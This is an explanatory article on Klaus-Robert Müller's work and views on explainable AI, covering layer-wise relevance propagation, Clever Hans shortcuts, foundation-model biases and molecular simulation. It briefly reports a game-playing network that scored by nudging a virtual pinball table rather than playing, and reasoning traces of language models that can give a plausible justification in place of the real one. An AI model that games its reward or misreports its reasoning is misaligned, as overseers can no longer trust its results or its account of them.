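# Klaus-Robert Müller's public views on explainable and trustworthy AI

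## Who Müller is and why he says AI must be explained

Klaus-Robert Müller is a German computer scientist who argues that accuracy alone does not justify relying on an AI model. In his view, people also need to see what the model's answers are based on, because a model can be right for bad reasons and because an accurate model may contain knowledge that nobody had before. Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that show which input features or parts of a model led to its output. Müller's group at Technische Universität (TU) Berlin helped create layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the most widely used of these methods.

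### Career

Müller studied physics in Karlsruhe from 1984 to 1989 and received a doctorate in computer science there in 1992. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which awarded him its Leibniz Prize for 2026, credits him and Vladimir Vapnik in *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* with setting out the principles of support vector machines in the 1990s. A support vector machine learns to sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. When a straight line can't separate the classes, the boundary can take a complicated shape that a person can't read off from the formula. Müller was therefore working with opaque models well before today's neural networks.

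Müller dates his first paper on explanation to 2010. In *Professor Dr Klaus-Robert Müller*, the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, says he has focused more on the subject since 2015, the year he and his colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation.

Müller has been a professor at TU Berlin since 2006 and a member of the Leopoldina since 2012. Since 2020 he has directed the Berlin unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning groups. With Volker Markl he leads BIFOLD, the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data, one of Germany's national AI centres. BIFOLD's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize awarded to Klaus-Robert Müller* dates their joint leadership from 1 July 2022, when the institute moved to permanent public funding, though he was already giving interviews as one of its directors in 2020. He led a team at Google during two one-year sabbaticals,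 at Google Brain in 2020/21 and at DeepMind in 2024/25, according to *Klaus-Robert Müller*, his speaker profile for the Berlin science conference Falling Walls.

### The case for explanation

Müller makes the case most plainly in an April 2020 interview, Bernstein Network's *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD* (2020). He said that models can predict well "for completely nonsensical and wrong reasons" because they use accidental features of the data. He called this "highly dangerous" and said engineers need transparency to find out what is going wrong and improve the model.

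Ordinary testing can miss such errors. Developers usually split their data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model and a test set for the final score. According to Fähndrich, Honekamp and colleagues (2022) in *Special Issue on Application of AI in Digital Forensics*, all three should have the same probability distribution. If a misleading cue runs through the whole collection, it is also in the test set, and a model that depends on it gets a high score.

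A common objection to requiring explanations is that people take medicines whose exact mechanism nobody fully understands, so good evaluation may be enough for AI too. Wojciech Samek, Müller's long-standing co-author, discussed this objection in an interview with Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert platform on AI. The comparison is partly right, because a test on fresh data from another hospital or another camera would expose many false cues without any explanation. But someone has to collect that data and guess which conditions to vary, and an explanation can reveal a suspicious cue that nobody had thought of testing for.

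The second part of the argument is trust, which Müller describes somewhat differently from the institutions that write about him. In the 2020 interview with the Bernstein Network, he treated trustworthy AI largely as a matter of engineering. He said that nobody can deal only with the ethics of AI and leave the technical side to others, and that people need easy-to-use tools for building systems that are fair, explainable and trustworthy. The Hector Fellow Academy's *New Video Portrait* (2026) focuses instead on the person affected by the system. It says that in sensitive fields such as medicine, trust in an AI-assisted diagnosis depends on being able to explain how the system reached it. The engineering version is easier to defend, because an explanation that exposes a false cue should lower trust, while one that merely looks plausible may raise it without good reason.

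Fähndrich, Povalej and colleagues (2022) interviewed Müller in *AI Expert Prof. Müller on XAI*, published in *KI*, the journal of the German Informatics Society's AI division. According to the publisher's unsigned summary, he discussed explainable AI (XAI) as a way to make algorithms transparent and trustworthy, particularly in digital forensics, the analysis of electronic traces of crime. He also touched on the ethics of AI in law enforcement, but the summary does not give his position on what the police should or should not do with it.

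The editors of the same issue, several of whom teach at police colleges, are more specific about why the field needs explanation. Investigators have to explain in court why a method and its result are usable, and Fähndrich and colleagues warn that errors could have fatal effects on people's lives. They add that large neural networks can be understood only to a limited extent, citing a 2019 book that Müller co-edited. They also report an argument from an article on classifying bloodstains with neural networks that the use of such methods should rest on control of the data and the learned features, not on trust. This is close to Müller's argument about engineering, but concerns a judge rather than an engineer.

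Müller's remaining reason for explaining AI is discovery. He has discussed it repeatedly in talks, from Max Planck Institute's *Toward Explainable AI* (2020) to a Vienna lecture of September 2026, Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AI for the Sciences* (2026), which was announced as covering ways to extract information from models "to further our understanding". According to the abstract of a talk in Singapore, NTU's *Seminar by Prof. Klaus Mueller* (2024), a model first learns to predict accurately, and XAI then extracts insight from it, even if the model is nonlinear. In a nonlinear model, the effect of one input depends on its size or on the other inputs, so no single list of weights describes what the model does. The abstract also lists detecting bugs and faulty data as a second use of the same methods.

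In *Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction* (2025), a Leopoldina interview before the academy's annual assembly on AI, Müller said that models now learn things nobody knew before, for example in quantum chemistry, and that with explainable AI "you can actually watch the system learn". Taken literally, this is slightly overstated, because most of his group's methods examine a model after training and so show what it has learned rather than how it learned it, unless researchers repeat the analysis at several stages of training. An explanation also describes the model, so someone must independently confirm a pattern found in it before that pattern counts as knowledge about molecules or tumours.

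### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

Müller's 2010 work already used post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a finished model that was not built to be readable. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter, Müller and colleagues measured how quickly a model's predicted probability changes when one input changes slightly. This quantity, the gradient, shows which small change would alter the prediction most, but not how much each input contributed to the prediction.

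Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does make that division. Bach, Binder and colleagues, again including Müller and Samek, introduced it in 2015 in *On Pixel-wise Explanations for Non-linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values coming in by learned weights, adds up the results and sends a number on to the next layer. LRP runs through the layers in the opposite direction:

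1. The analyst feeds the network one input, say a photograph, and records the output of every neuron along with the final score for a class such as "horse".
2. That score becomes the relevance of the output neuron, the total to share out.
3. The method divides the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed.
4. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it gets from them. The division then repeats, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

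The result is usually a heatmap, a picture that colours each part of the image by how much it contributed to the decision. In the basic rule, neuron j has output aⱼ, and wⱼₖ is the weight on its connection to neuron k. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, then neuron j gets

Rⱼ←ₖ = (aⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ) × Rₖ

where the sum runs over all neurons i that feed k. Suppose two inputs have the values 2 and 1, their weights are 1 and 3, and there is a relevance of 10 to share out. The contributions are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3, which add up to 5. The first input gets two fifths of 10, which is 4, and the second gets three fifths, which is 6. The larger input ends up with the smaller share because its weight is lower. For the same weighted sum the gradient would be 1 and 3, simply the weights, whatever values the inputs had.

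The shares add up to the 10 that went in. This conservation from layer to layer lets a reader treat a heatmap as a breakdown of the score. But the shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the second weight changes from 3 to −1.9, the contributions become 2 and −1.9, which sum to only 0.1, and the shares become 200 and −190. They still add up to 10, but a slight change in either input would change them drastically. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed variants of the rule. One adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.9, the shares shrink to 20 and −19, but they add up to only 1, so nine tenths of the relevance is lost. Another variant treats positive and negative contributions separately. Analysts have to choose among these rules, and different choices can give different heatmaps for the same decision.

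*Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, a July 2025 retrospective from Fraunhofer HHI, calls LRP the first method to explain neural networks' decisions systematically. This is the developers' own assessment, as Samek heads the Berlin institute's AI department, and gradient methods came earlier. LRP's practical strengths are less open to dispute. It takes little compute, and analysts can apply it to language models with billions of parameters. In one well-known case, it revealed that a model was recognising horse pictures by a copyright watermark.

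### Rudin's objection and the reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this is the wrong project for high-stakes decisions. She argued this in her 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, is simple enough that a person can follow its decision directly.

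Rudin argues, in part, that an explanation that agreed with the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also objects that heatmaps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. For example, in a photograph of a husky, the heatmap for "Siberian husky" looks much like the one for "transverse flute".

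Rudin also makes an empirical claim, that people don't generally have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a handful of rules using only age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. If so, a court gains nothing by using the opaque tool, even if it comes with a good explanation.

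*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a 2021 review that Müller wrote with Samek, Grégoire Montavon and two others, offers material for a reply. The review deals mainly with post-hoc methods and treats faithfulness as measurable. In a test called pixel-flipping, the analyst removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, a few at a time, and tracks the model's score. If the score falls steeply, the heatmap has identified pixels the model uses; if it hardly changes, the heatmap is misleading. An incomplete explanation can therefore still be useful, provided someone has checked how accurately it reflects the model.

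This weakens the logical argument but doesn't refute it. Pixel-flipping compares rankings of pixels but cannot show how the network combines them, which was Rudin's complaint about the husky. Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data, which may be part of why the score falls.

Much then depends on the kind of data. When the inputs are a few dozen meaningful variables, as in a bail decision, Rudin's case is very strong, and Müller's general argument for transparency gives no reason to prefer the opaque model. In raw images, sound or molecular structures, single inputs mean too little to build short rules from. Rudin's group has built readable image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but even these rely on a neural network to measure the similarity. Her thesis concerns high-stakes decisions, so it hardly applies to Müller's interest in discovery.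 A researcher who hopes to learn an unknown pattern from a model has good reason not to restrict the model's form too tightly in advance.

### Additions since 2025

Recent work from Berlin partly addresses the complaint that a heatmap shows only which parts of an input a model uses. Samek told Fraunhofer HHI in 2025 that he expects the field to move from purely post-hoc analysis towards explanation as part of how people work with a system. He also described SemanticLens, a tool meant to make the function of every neuron transparent, and compared the task to documenting each of the four million parts of an Airbus. These are Samek's views and not necessarily Müller's.

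Müller's own group has been changing the questions an explanation can answer. BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* lists XpertAI, by Simon Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, which won a best paper award at an XAI conference in July 2025. XpertAI lets users of models that predict a quantity ask why a prediction falls in one range of values rather than another. Symbolic XAI, which the institute presented in February 2026, assigns relevance to logical combinations of features, such as one word occurring without another, whereas a heatmap would score each word separately. Both methods bring explanations closer to the reasons a person might give, but they remain post-hoc, so Rudin's question about faithfulness applies to them too.

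Meanwhile, the reasoning that language models write out before answering has become another common kind of explanation. It is easy to read, but in *KI außer Kontrolle*, a September 2026 article in 1E9, the journalist Michael Förtsch notes that it can leave out steps or give a plausible justification in place of the real one. LRP avoids that weakness because it uses the network's internal values rather than the model's own account, but a map of relevant words still falls far short of explaining why a model acted as it did.

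## Models that are right for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that became famous around 1900 because he seemed to do arithmetic. He got 90% of his sums right, according to TU Berlin's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release on research by Müller and his colleagues. He was reacting to visual cues that his questioners gave without realising it, as the Berlin research institute ZIB explains. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst exposed this in 1907 by showing that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. In machine learning, the Clever Hans effect means that a model gets right answers by using a cue that happens to accompany the answer in its data but has nothing to do with the task.

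Müller argues that a good test score doesn't rule this out, so developers have to check what the model uses. In the press release he called systems with such strategies "completely useless in practice" and warned of enormous dangers in medical diagnosis and security-critical areas. He also thought it "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems then in use relied on them. That figure was a guess, since the study behind the press release examined two image classifiers and some game-playing networks, not a sample of systems in use. "Completely useless" is too strong, because a model can use a false cue for some inputs and a sound one for the rest.

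*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which has Müller as one of its two senior authors, makes the point more carefully. It accepts that testing on independent data is valid in theory, but argues that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative and that nobody can try every variation of the input.

### The horse classifier

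Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarised local image patterns and passed the summary to a support vector machine. The other was a deep neural network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The comparison used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of the right class above the others. The two scored almost the same on horses, with 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Over all 20 classes, the network scored much higher, at 72.12% against 59.99%.

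Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a small copyright notice, in that corner. The tag appeared in both the training and test pictures and had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The heatmap had shown the researchers what to edit, but the edits are stronger evidence because the researchers changed one thing and observed the effect on the answer.

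The same classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them. Given a shipwreck on land, it computed evidence against "boat" and labelled the image "aeroplane". Water is a less clear-cut case than the tag, because boats are usually on water and people use context too. Relying on water is a fault only if someone needs the model to recognise boats elsewhere.

A network that played the Atari game Video Pinball ignored the flippers and scored by nudging the virtual table, just gently enough to avoid a penalty. The study describes this as cheating by human standards but also as a rational way to maximise the score. Whether a reason is wrong therefore depends on what people wanted the model to do, which a heatmap cannot show.

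### Sorting many heatmaps at once

Looking through heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person only has to inspect the groups:

1. LRP produces a heatmap for every picture of a class.
2. The program shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. It links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, the ones most like it.
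4. From these links it calculates a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, which indicate how many separate groups there are.
5. An analyst looks at the groups and judges whether each strategy makes sense.

The calculation in step 4 uses the matrix L = D − W. W holds the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D holds each heatmap's total link strength on its diagonal. The number of zero eigenvalues of L equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, if four heatmaps form two separate pairs, each linked at strength 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of 0.1 then joins a heatmap in one pair to a heatmap in the other, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump from 0.1 to 2 still points to two groups.

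SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognise horse pictures: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also found a fault in the apparently sound neural network. The researchers had made pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border. In aeroplane pictures this mostly produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use. Changing the padding strongly affected its predictions. The team had missed the fault when inspecting the heatmaps by hand.

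The tag and the padding are both near the edge of the picture. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it is probably worse at finding a false cue that appears in different places in different pictures.

### Faults inherited from a shared model

Lapuschkin and colleagues thought earlier training on ImageNet partly explained why the neural network relied more on the objects themselves than on their surroundings. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when the fault is in the foundation model itself. Müller is a corresponding author of the paper, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025.

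Foundation models are typically trained on data without labels, which is called unsupervised learning. An image model of this kind turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a representation, and developers train their own classifiers on these lists. If the representations record the writing on an X-ray well and the lungs poorly, every classifier trained on them gets poor information about the lungs.

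Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to find such faults before anyone builds a classifier. BiLRP extends LRP to explain why a model treats two pictures as similar. The similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two pictures' lists. BiLRP divides each number among the regions of its picture, then multiplies the shares for every pair of regions, one from each picture. If a stamp in one picture contributes 3 to a number and a stamp in the other contributes 2 to the matching number, that pair adds 6 to the similarity.

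In the medical example, the researchers built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a medical-image version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match pictures with text. They combined 2,597 older chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 images from a GitHub collection, 342 of them positive. The classifier reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. On the GitHub images alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and the classifier wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated positive X-rays as similar because of written annotations on them.

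The case is a good warning, but it doesn't show how much of the error came from PubMedCLIP. The test set had only 25 negative GitHub images, so the 40% false-positive rate amounts to ten images. All the positive images came from GitHub too, so a classifier could do well just by telling the two collections apart. The main results include no comparison model trained on the same X-rays without PubMedCLIP.

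The other experiments are easier to interpret, because the researchers changed the data deliberately and then tried a repair:

| Model and task | Original data | Changed data | Changed data after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck (accuracy) | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, factory defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, factory defects (F1) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

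The truck test added a logo to every picture, and an ordinary network trained with labels lost only 0.6 points. The repair removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text. The classifier on top needed no special treatment. This is the main advantage of repairing the shared model, because one correction can benefit every task that depends on it.

The factory models look for products that differ from faultless examples. D2Neighbors, a simple model that compares pictures pixel by pixel, missed 4% of defects. That rose to 26% when the researchers changed only how they shrank the photographs, switching to a better method that smooths out fine detail. Fine-grained noise had been raising the model's anomaly scores, and without it many defective products looked normal. Blurring the input from the start solved most of the problem.

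Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method causes these faults more than the data does. Text in pictures helps CLIP match them with captions, so CLIP relies heavily on it. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learned to match different crops of the same photograph. The logo didn't mislead them, but they focused on people holding fish rather than on the fish. On fish pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. The contrast with CLIP supports the conclusion, but CLIP had also learned from different pictures, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of method and data.

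In BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, Müller called the effect in unsupervised learning "a cause for concern" because so many applications build on unsupervised learning. He also said explainable AI was an effective way to detect and address the effect. The study supports him on detection, but its evidence on repair is narrower, since it covers CLIP and the factory models but not the X-ray model, and all the experiments used images.

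### Hospital signatures in tissue images

A related problem occurs in histopathology, diagnosis from tissue samples viewed under a microscope or as digital images. Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which leaves a recognisable signature on the slides. In *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, with Müller as last author, tested whether foundation models pick up this signature. Their benchmark, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

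All 20 models had the problem to some degree. BIFOLD reports that the researchers could identify the hospital a sample came from with 88–98% accuracy using the models' representations. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it had associated the sample's hospital with healthy tissue.

A model's representation can encode which hospital a sample came from without the diagnosis depending on it. The risk of such dependence is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the training data, for example when one clinic supplies most of the cancer cases. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024) found that site information can harm classifiers on such unbalanced data. De Jong and colleagues gave more direct evidence in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025).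 Their classifiers tended to confuse a sample with other kinds of tissue from the same hospital, as one would expect if the hospital signature influenced the answer.

PathoROB's robustness index measures how far biology outweighs the hospital signature when a model judges which images are alike. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a separate benchmark for prostate cancer models, the preprint by Kömen and colleagues reported scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is perfect. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, as did models that combine images with text reports, even though learning from text had led CLIP to rely on logos.

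Kömen and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining the models, by standardising the colours or correcting the representations, but could not eliminate them. Newer work adjusts the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. In November, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reported gains for every model tested, with scores approaching 0.9, though the representations separated some tissue types slightly less well.

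Several of the PathoROB researchers work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that uses the benchmark to promote its own model. But the data and code are public, so competitors can check the results.

This research strongly supports Müller's claim that a good score isn't enough. It gives less support to the claim that explanation is the remedy, because the main evidence came from statistical comparisons of hospitals, not from heatmaps. A difference in staining affects the whole slide, so a map of important regions might not reveal it.

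### Whether heatmaps can be trusted

People can find faulty models by looking at explanations only if the explanations depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether they do by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so its heatmaps should change. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

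Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that works on the last image-processing layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps still showed a convincing outline of the object after the network had lost everything it had learned in training. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced similar pictures. Some other methods produced heatmaps that looked much the same even though their values had changed completely.

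Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP directly in *When Explanations Lie*, which Adebayo and colleagues had not done. They found that heatmaps from the commonly used variants of LRP are largely unaffected by a network's later layers. In one example, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were almost identical.

The cause is easiest to see in the variant that passes back only positive contributions. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, A and B. A passes 70% of its relevance to A in the layer below and 30% to B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. The explanation for "cat" starts with all the relevance on A, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on B. After one layer, the split between A and B is 70/30 for "cat" and 40/60 for "dog". After two layers it is 61/39 and 52/48, and after three it is about 58/42 and 56/44, so the two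 explanations converge. Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens under fairly general conditions when all the shares are positive, and observed it in two widely used image networks.

The basic LRP rule avoids the problem because it keeps negative contributions, but its shares can become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Analysts often choose the other variants because they give cleaner pictures, but those pictures are cleaner partly because they leave out information about the decision.

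The criticism affects parts of the 2019 Clever Hans study. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the positive-only rule for the Atari networks and, for the neural network that classified photographs, a setting that Sixt and colleagues later found to converge. The horse finding is better supported, because the Fisher vector classifier isn't a deep network and the researchers confirmed the result by adding and removing the tag. They also confirmed the aeroplane finding by changing the padding.

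Müller and several colleagues argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2022) that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. An uninformative, noisy heatmap can score well simply because it changes a lot. And when only the upper layers are random, the lower ones still respond strongly to the same parts of the picture, so even a faithful heatmap should change only partly. This is a good answer to a simple pass-or-fail reading of the test, but it doesn't answer the cat and dog example, which involved no randomisation.

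*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain how one family of methods can expose false cues yet barely react when a model's weights are randomized. It argues that the methods' heatmaps show which input information went into a decision, not how much each part mattered. On that reading, a heatmap can reveal that a copyright tag plays a role but is a poor guide to how large that role is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly attributes many failures to using a method for a question it was not designed to answer.

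Someone can also manipulate a heatmap to deceive. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019), Müller, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and their colleagues made changes to pictures that a person would hardly notice. The network's output stayed almost the same, but the heatmap changed into one they had chosen in advance. An auditor who receives only a picture and its heatmap therefore can't rely on the heatmap if the supplier has a reason to cheat.

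A supplier may not even need to tamper with anything. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) point out that almost equally accurate models can give very different weight to the same inputs. A supplier could train many such models and present the one with the most convenient explanation.

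## What AI should do in science and medicine

Müller expects a great deal from AI in research, despite his warnings about false cues. In his 2025 interview with the Leopoldina, he said AI now creates new knowledge in fields including mathematics and quantum chemistry. When the interviewer asked whether AI was outsmarting humans, he answered "Not at all" and called the systems "supporting tools". He said mathematicians could use them to find better proofs, and doctors could use them for routine diagnosis and decisions about rare diseases.

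When he received the Leibniz Prize in March 2026, Müller said in BIFOLD's *Fundamental research shaping modern AI* (2026) that young scientists must still learn the mathematical and technical foundations of their field, because otherwise they can't judge whether AI-generated results are correct or any good. He also advised against concentrating only on foundation models, since AI is "far richer than just foundation models".

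Paraphrasing a video interview, the Hector Fellow Academy wrote in July 2026 that Müller sees AI's greatest promise in scientific breakthroughs, not in ever more powerful algorithms. BIFOLD's *How AI Is Changing the Questions We Ask* quotes him from the same video, where he compares bringing AI into the sciences to giving gold miners a shovel that lets them keep digging for another century.

### Quantum chemistry

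During a research stay in Los Angeles in 2011, Müller thought of using machine learning to predict the results of the Schrödinger equation. The equation describes how electrons behave around a given arrangement of atomic nuclei, and chemists can use its solution to work out a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. It can be solved exactly only for the smallest systems, and even good approximations need far more computing time as the number of electrons grows. BIFOLD says machine learning can determine some molecular properties about 20 million times faster than traditional methods. At that speed, a day-long calculation would take about four thousandths of a second.

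The method works as follows:

1. Researchers calculate the energies and forces of many small structures with a conventional quantum-chemical method.
2. They train a neural network to predict these values from the types and positions of the atoms.
3. In a simulation, the network predicts the forces, the program moves every atom a tiny step, and the cycle repeats.

The network is fast because researchers do the slow calculations in advance. For a new molecule, it estimates the answer from the examples in its training data instead of solving the equation, so researchers can be somewhat less certain of the result. Its errors can grow where examples are scarce, and it also learns any errors in the conventional method.

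SO3LR, which Müller named in March 2026 as one of his group's foundation models, is a model of this kind for biological molecules. The first version learned from about 4 million structures containing eight chemical elements. Its successor, which Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues (2026), in *SO3LR Tauri*, presented in November with Müller as a co-author, learned from about 148 million structures and covers 85 elements. It adds up four kinds of energy:

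E(total) = E(repulsion) + E(network) + E(electric) + E(dispersion)

The neural network supplies the second term, which depends on each atom's surroundings. The other terms are physical formulas for the repulsion between atoms that come too close, the forces between electric charges, and dispersion, a weak attraction between all atoms. The network also estimates the charges and some other values used in the last two formulas. Kabylda, Igor Poltavsky and Alexandre Tkatchenko note in their contribution to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) that the network has a symmetry built in, so when the molecule rotates, the predicted forces rotate with it.

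The electric formula is necessary because the network covers only a limited distance. In the medium-sized model, each atom receives information from neighbours up to 4.5 ångströms away (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). This happens three times, so nothing more than 13.5 ångströms away can affect the network's result. But two single charges 20 ångströms apart in a vacuum still have an interaction energy of about 17 kilocalories per mole, far more than the error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole that chemists often regard as good accuracy.

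Kabylda and colleagues compared both generations with more accurate quantum-chemical calculations. The table gives the average error in interaction energy, in kilocalories per mole:

| Test | First SO3LR | New medium-sized model |
|---|---|---|
| Varied pairs of molecules | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Pairs of DNA and RNA bases | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Small models of a drug bound to a protein | 2.67 | 1.24 |
| Larger protein binding sites | 8.75 | 3.81 |

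The first model was still slightly better than the new one on several of the datasets that had made up most of its training. The new model also made much larger errors in predicting forces for compounds containing metals than for proteins. One of the conventional methods used to produce the training data made the hydrogen bonds in water too orderly, and the researchers had to change the share of water in the data to correct this.

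The models also reproduced laboratory measurements, including the densities of water and organic solvents, without separate adjustment for each substance. Kabylda and colleagues say the models' speed and their predictions of reaction barriers and some liquid properties still need work. Each time step, typically a millionth of a billionth of a second, takes 0.7 to 3.2 millionths of a second to compute per atom. At that rate, simulating 100,000 atoms for one millionth of a second would take two to ten years on a single graphics processor.

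SO3LR is a good example of Müller's point that AI is richer than foundation models. It is a foundation model, but part of its reliability comes from physics that people wrote into it, and its largest version has fewer than 2 million adjustable parameters. It is a weaker example of explanation leading to discovery, because researchers learn from it mainly by running simulations, not by examining what the network has learned. Müller plans to spend part of his prize money on connecting these models with experiments, where he says significant research is still needed.

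### Breast cancer

Explanation played a more direct part in Müller's work with Frederick Klauschen, a pathologist at the Berlin hospital Charité. According to Berlin University Alliance (2019), their partnership began when one of Klauschen's researchers asked Müller for advice. Müller declined because he thought such fundamental questions required close cooperation, and he suggested a joint project instead.

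Binder, Bockmayr and colleagues studied breast cancer in *Morphological and molecular breast cancer profiling through explainable machine learning* (2021). A microscope image shows where the cells in a tumour are, but not most of the molecules in them. Molecular tests measure many of these molecules, but usually for a whole piece of tissue at once. In Healthcare in Europe's *New system to make AI diagnosis explainable*, Müller called the connection between the two kinds of data the "decisive link" that was still missing.

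The researchers combined images of stained breast tissue with molecular data, such as DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. They trained models to find cancer cells and immune cells that had entered the tumour, and to predict molecular features from the images alone. Heatmaps showed which parts of the tissue each prediction depended on.

The heatmaps suggested where in an image the measured molecular features might be found. For example, if a model predicts high activity of a gene mainly from areas full of immune cells, researchers have a reason to look for that activity there. Without a heatmap, an accurate prediction would show only that the image contained some relevant information.

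*Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), an earlier paper on the same approach, describes two checks. In one, the researchers repeated an analysis of links between tissue structure and groups of genes after randomly shuffling the labels. Shuffling breaks any real connection between image and molecule, so links that still appear must come from the method. In the other, they made artificial images in which geometric shapes stood for types of tissue, and gave each shape its own molecular properties. Because they knew the right answer, they could confirm that the method connected each property with the right shape.

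These checks show that the method can find real links, but they don't establish where a particular molecule is in a patient's tumour, because a model may predict it from a neighbouring structure or from how a hospital stains its tissue. A laboratory could check the location with antibodies that colour a chosen protein, and the 2018 paper proposes its method to supplement this staining, not replace it. When the 2021 study appeared, a press release on the science news service idw said that certification and tests in routine diagnosis were still to come.

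Müller's recent work on tissue uses larger, general models. He told BIFOLD in March 2026 that SO3LR and Atlas-2, a foundation model for histopathology, provide a basis for studying complex questions even when data is limited. A researcher with tissue from a few dozen patients can start from features Atlas-2 has already learned. *Morphology signal in whole slide image foundation models can automatically triage slides* (2026) lists the first Atlas as a joint product of the Mayo Clinic, Charité and the company Aignostics. Müller next wants to add protein measurements and radiological images to the group's histopathology models. Any hidden cues that researchers inherit from a shared model like these would be especially hard to detect in a small dataset.

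### Mathematics and physics in 2026

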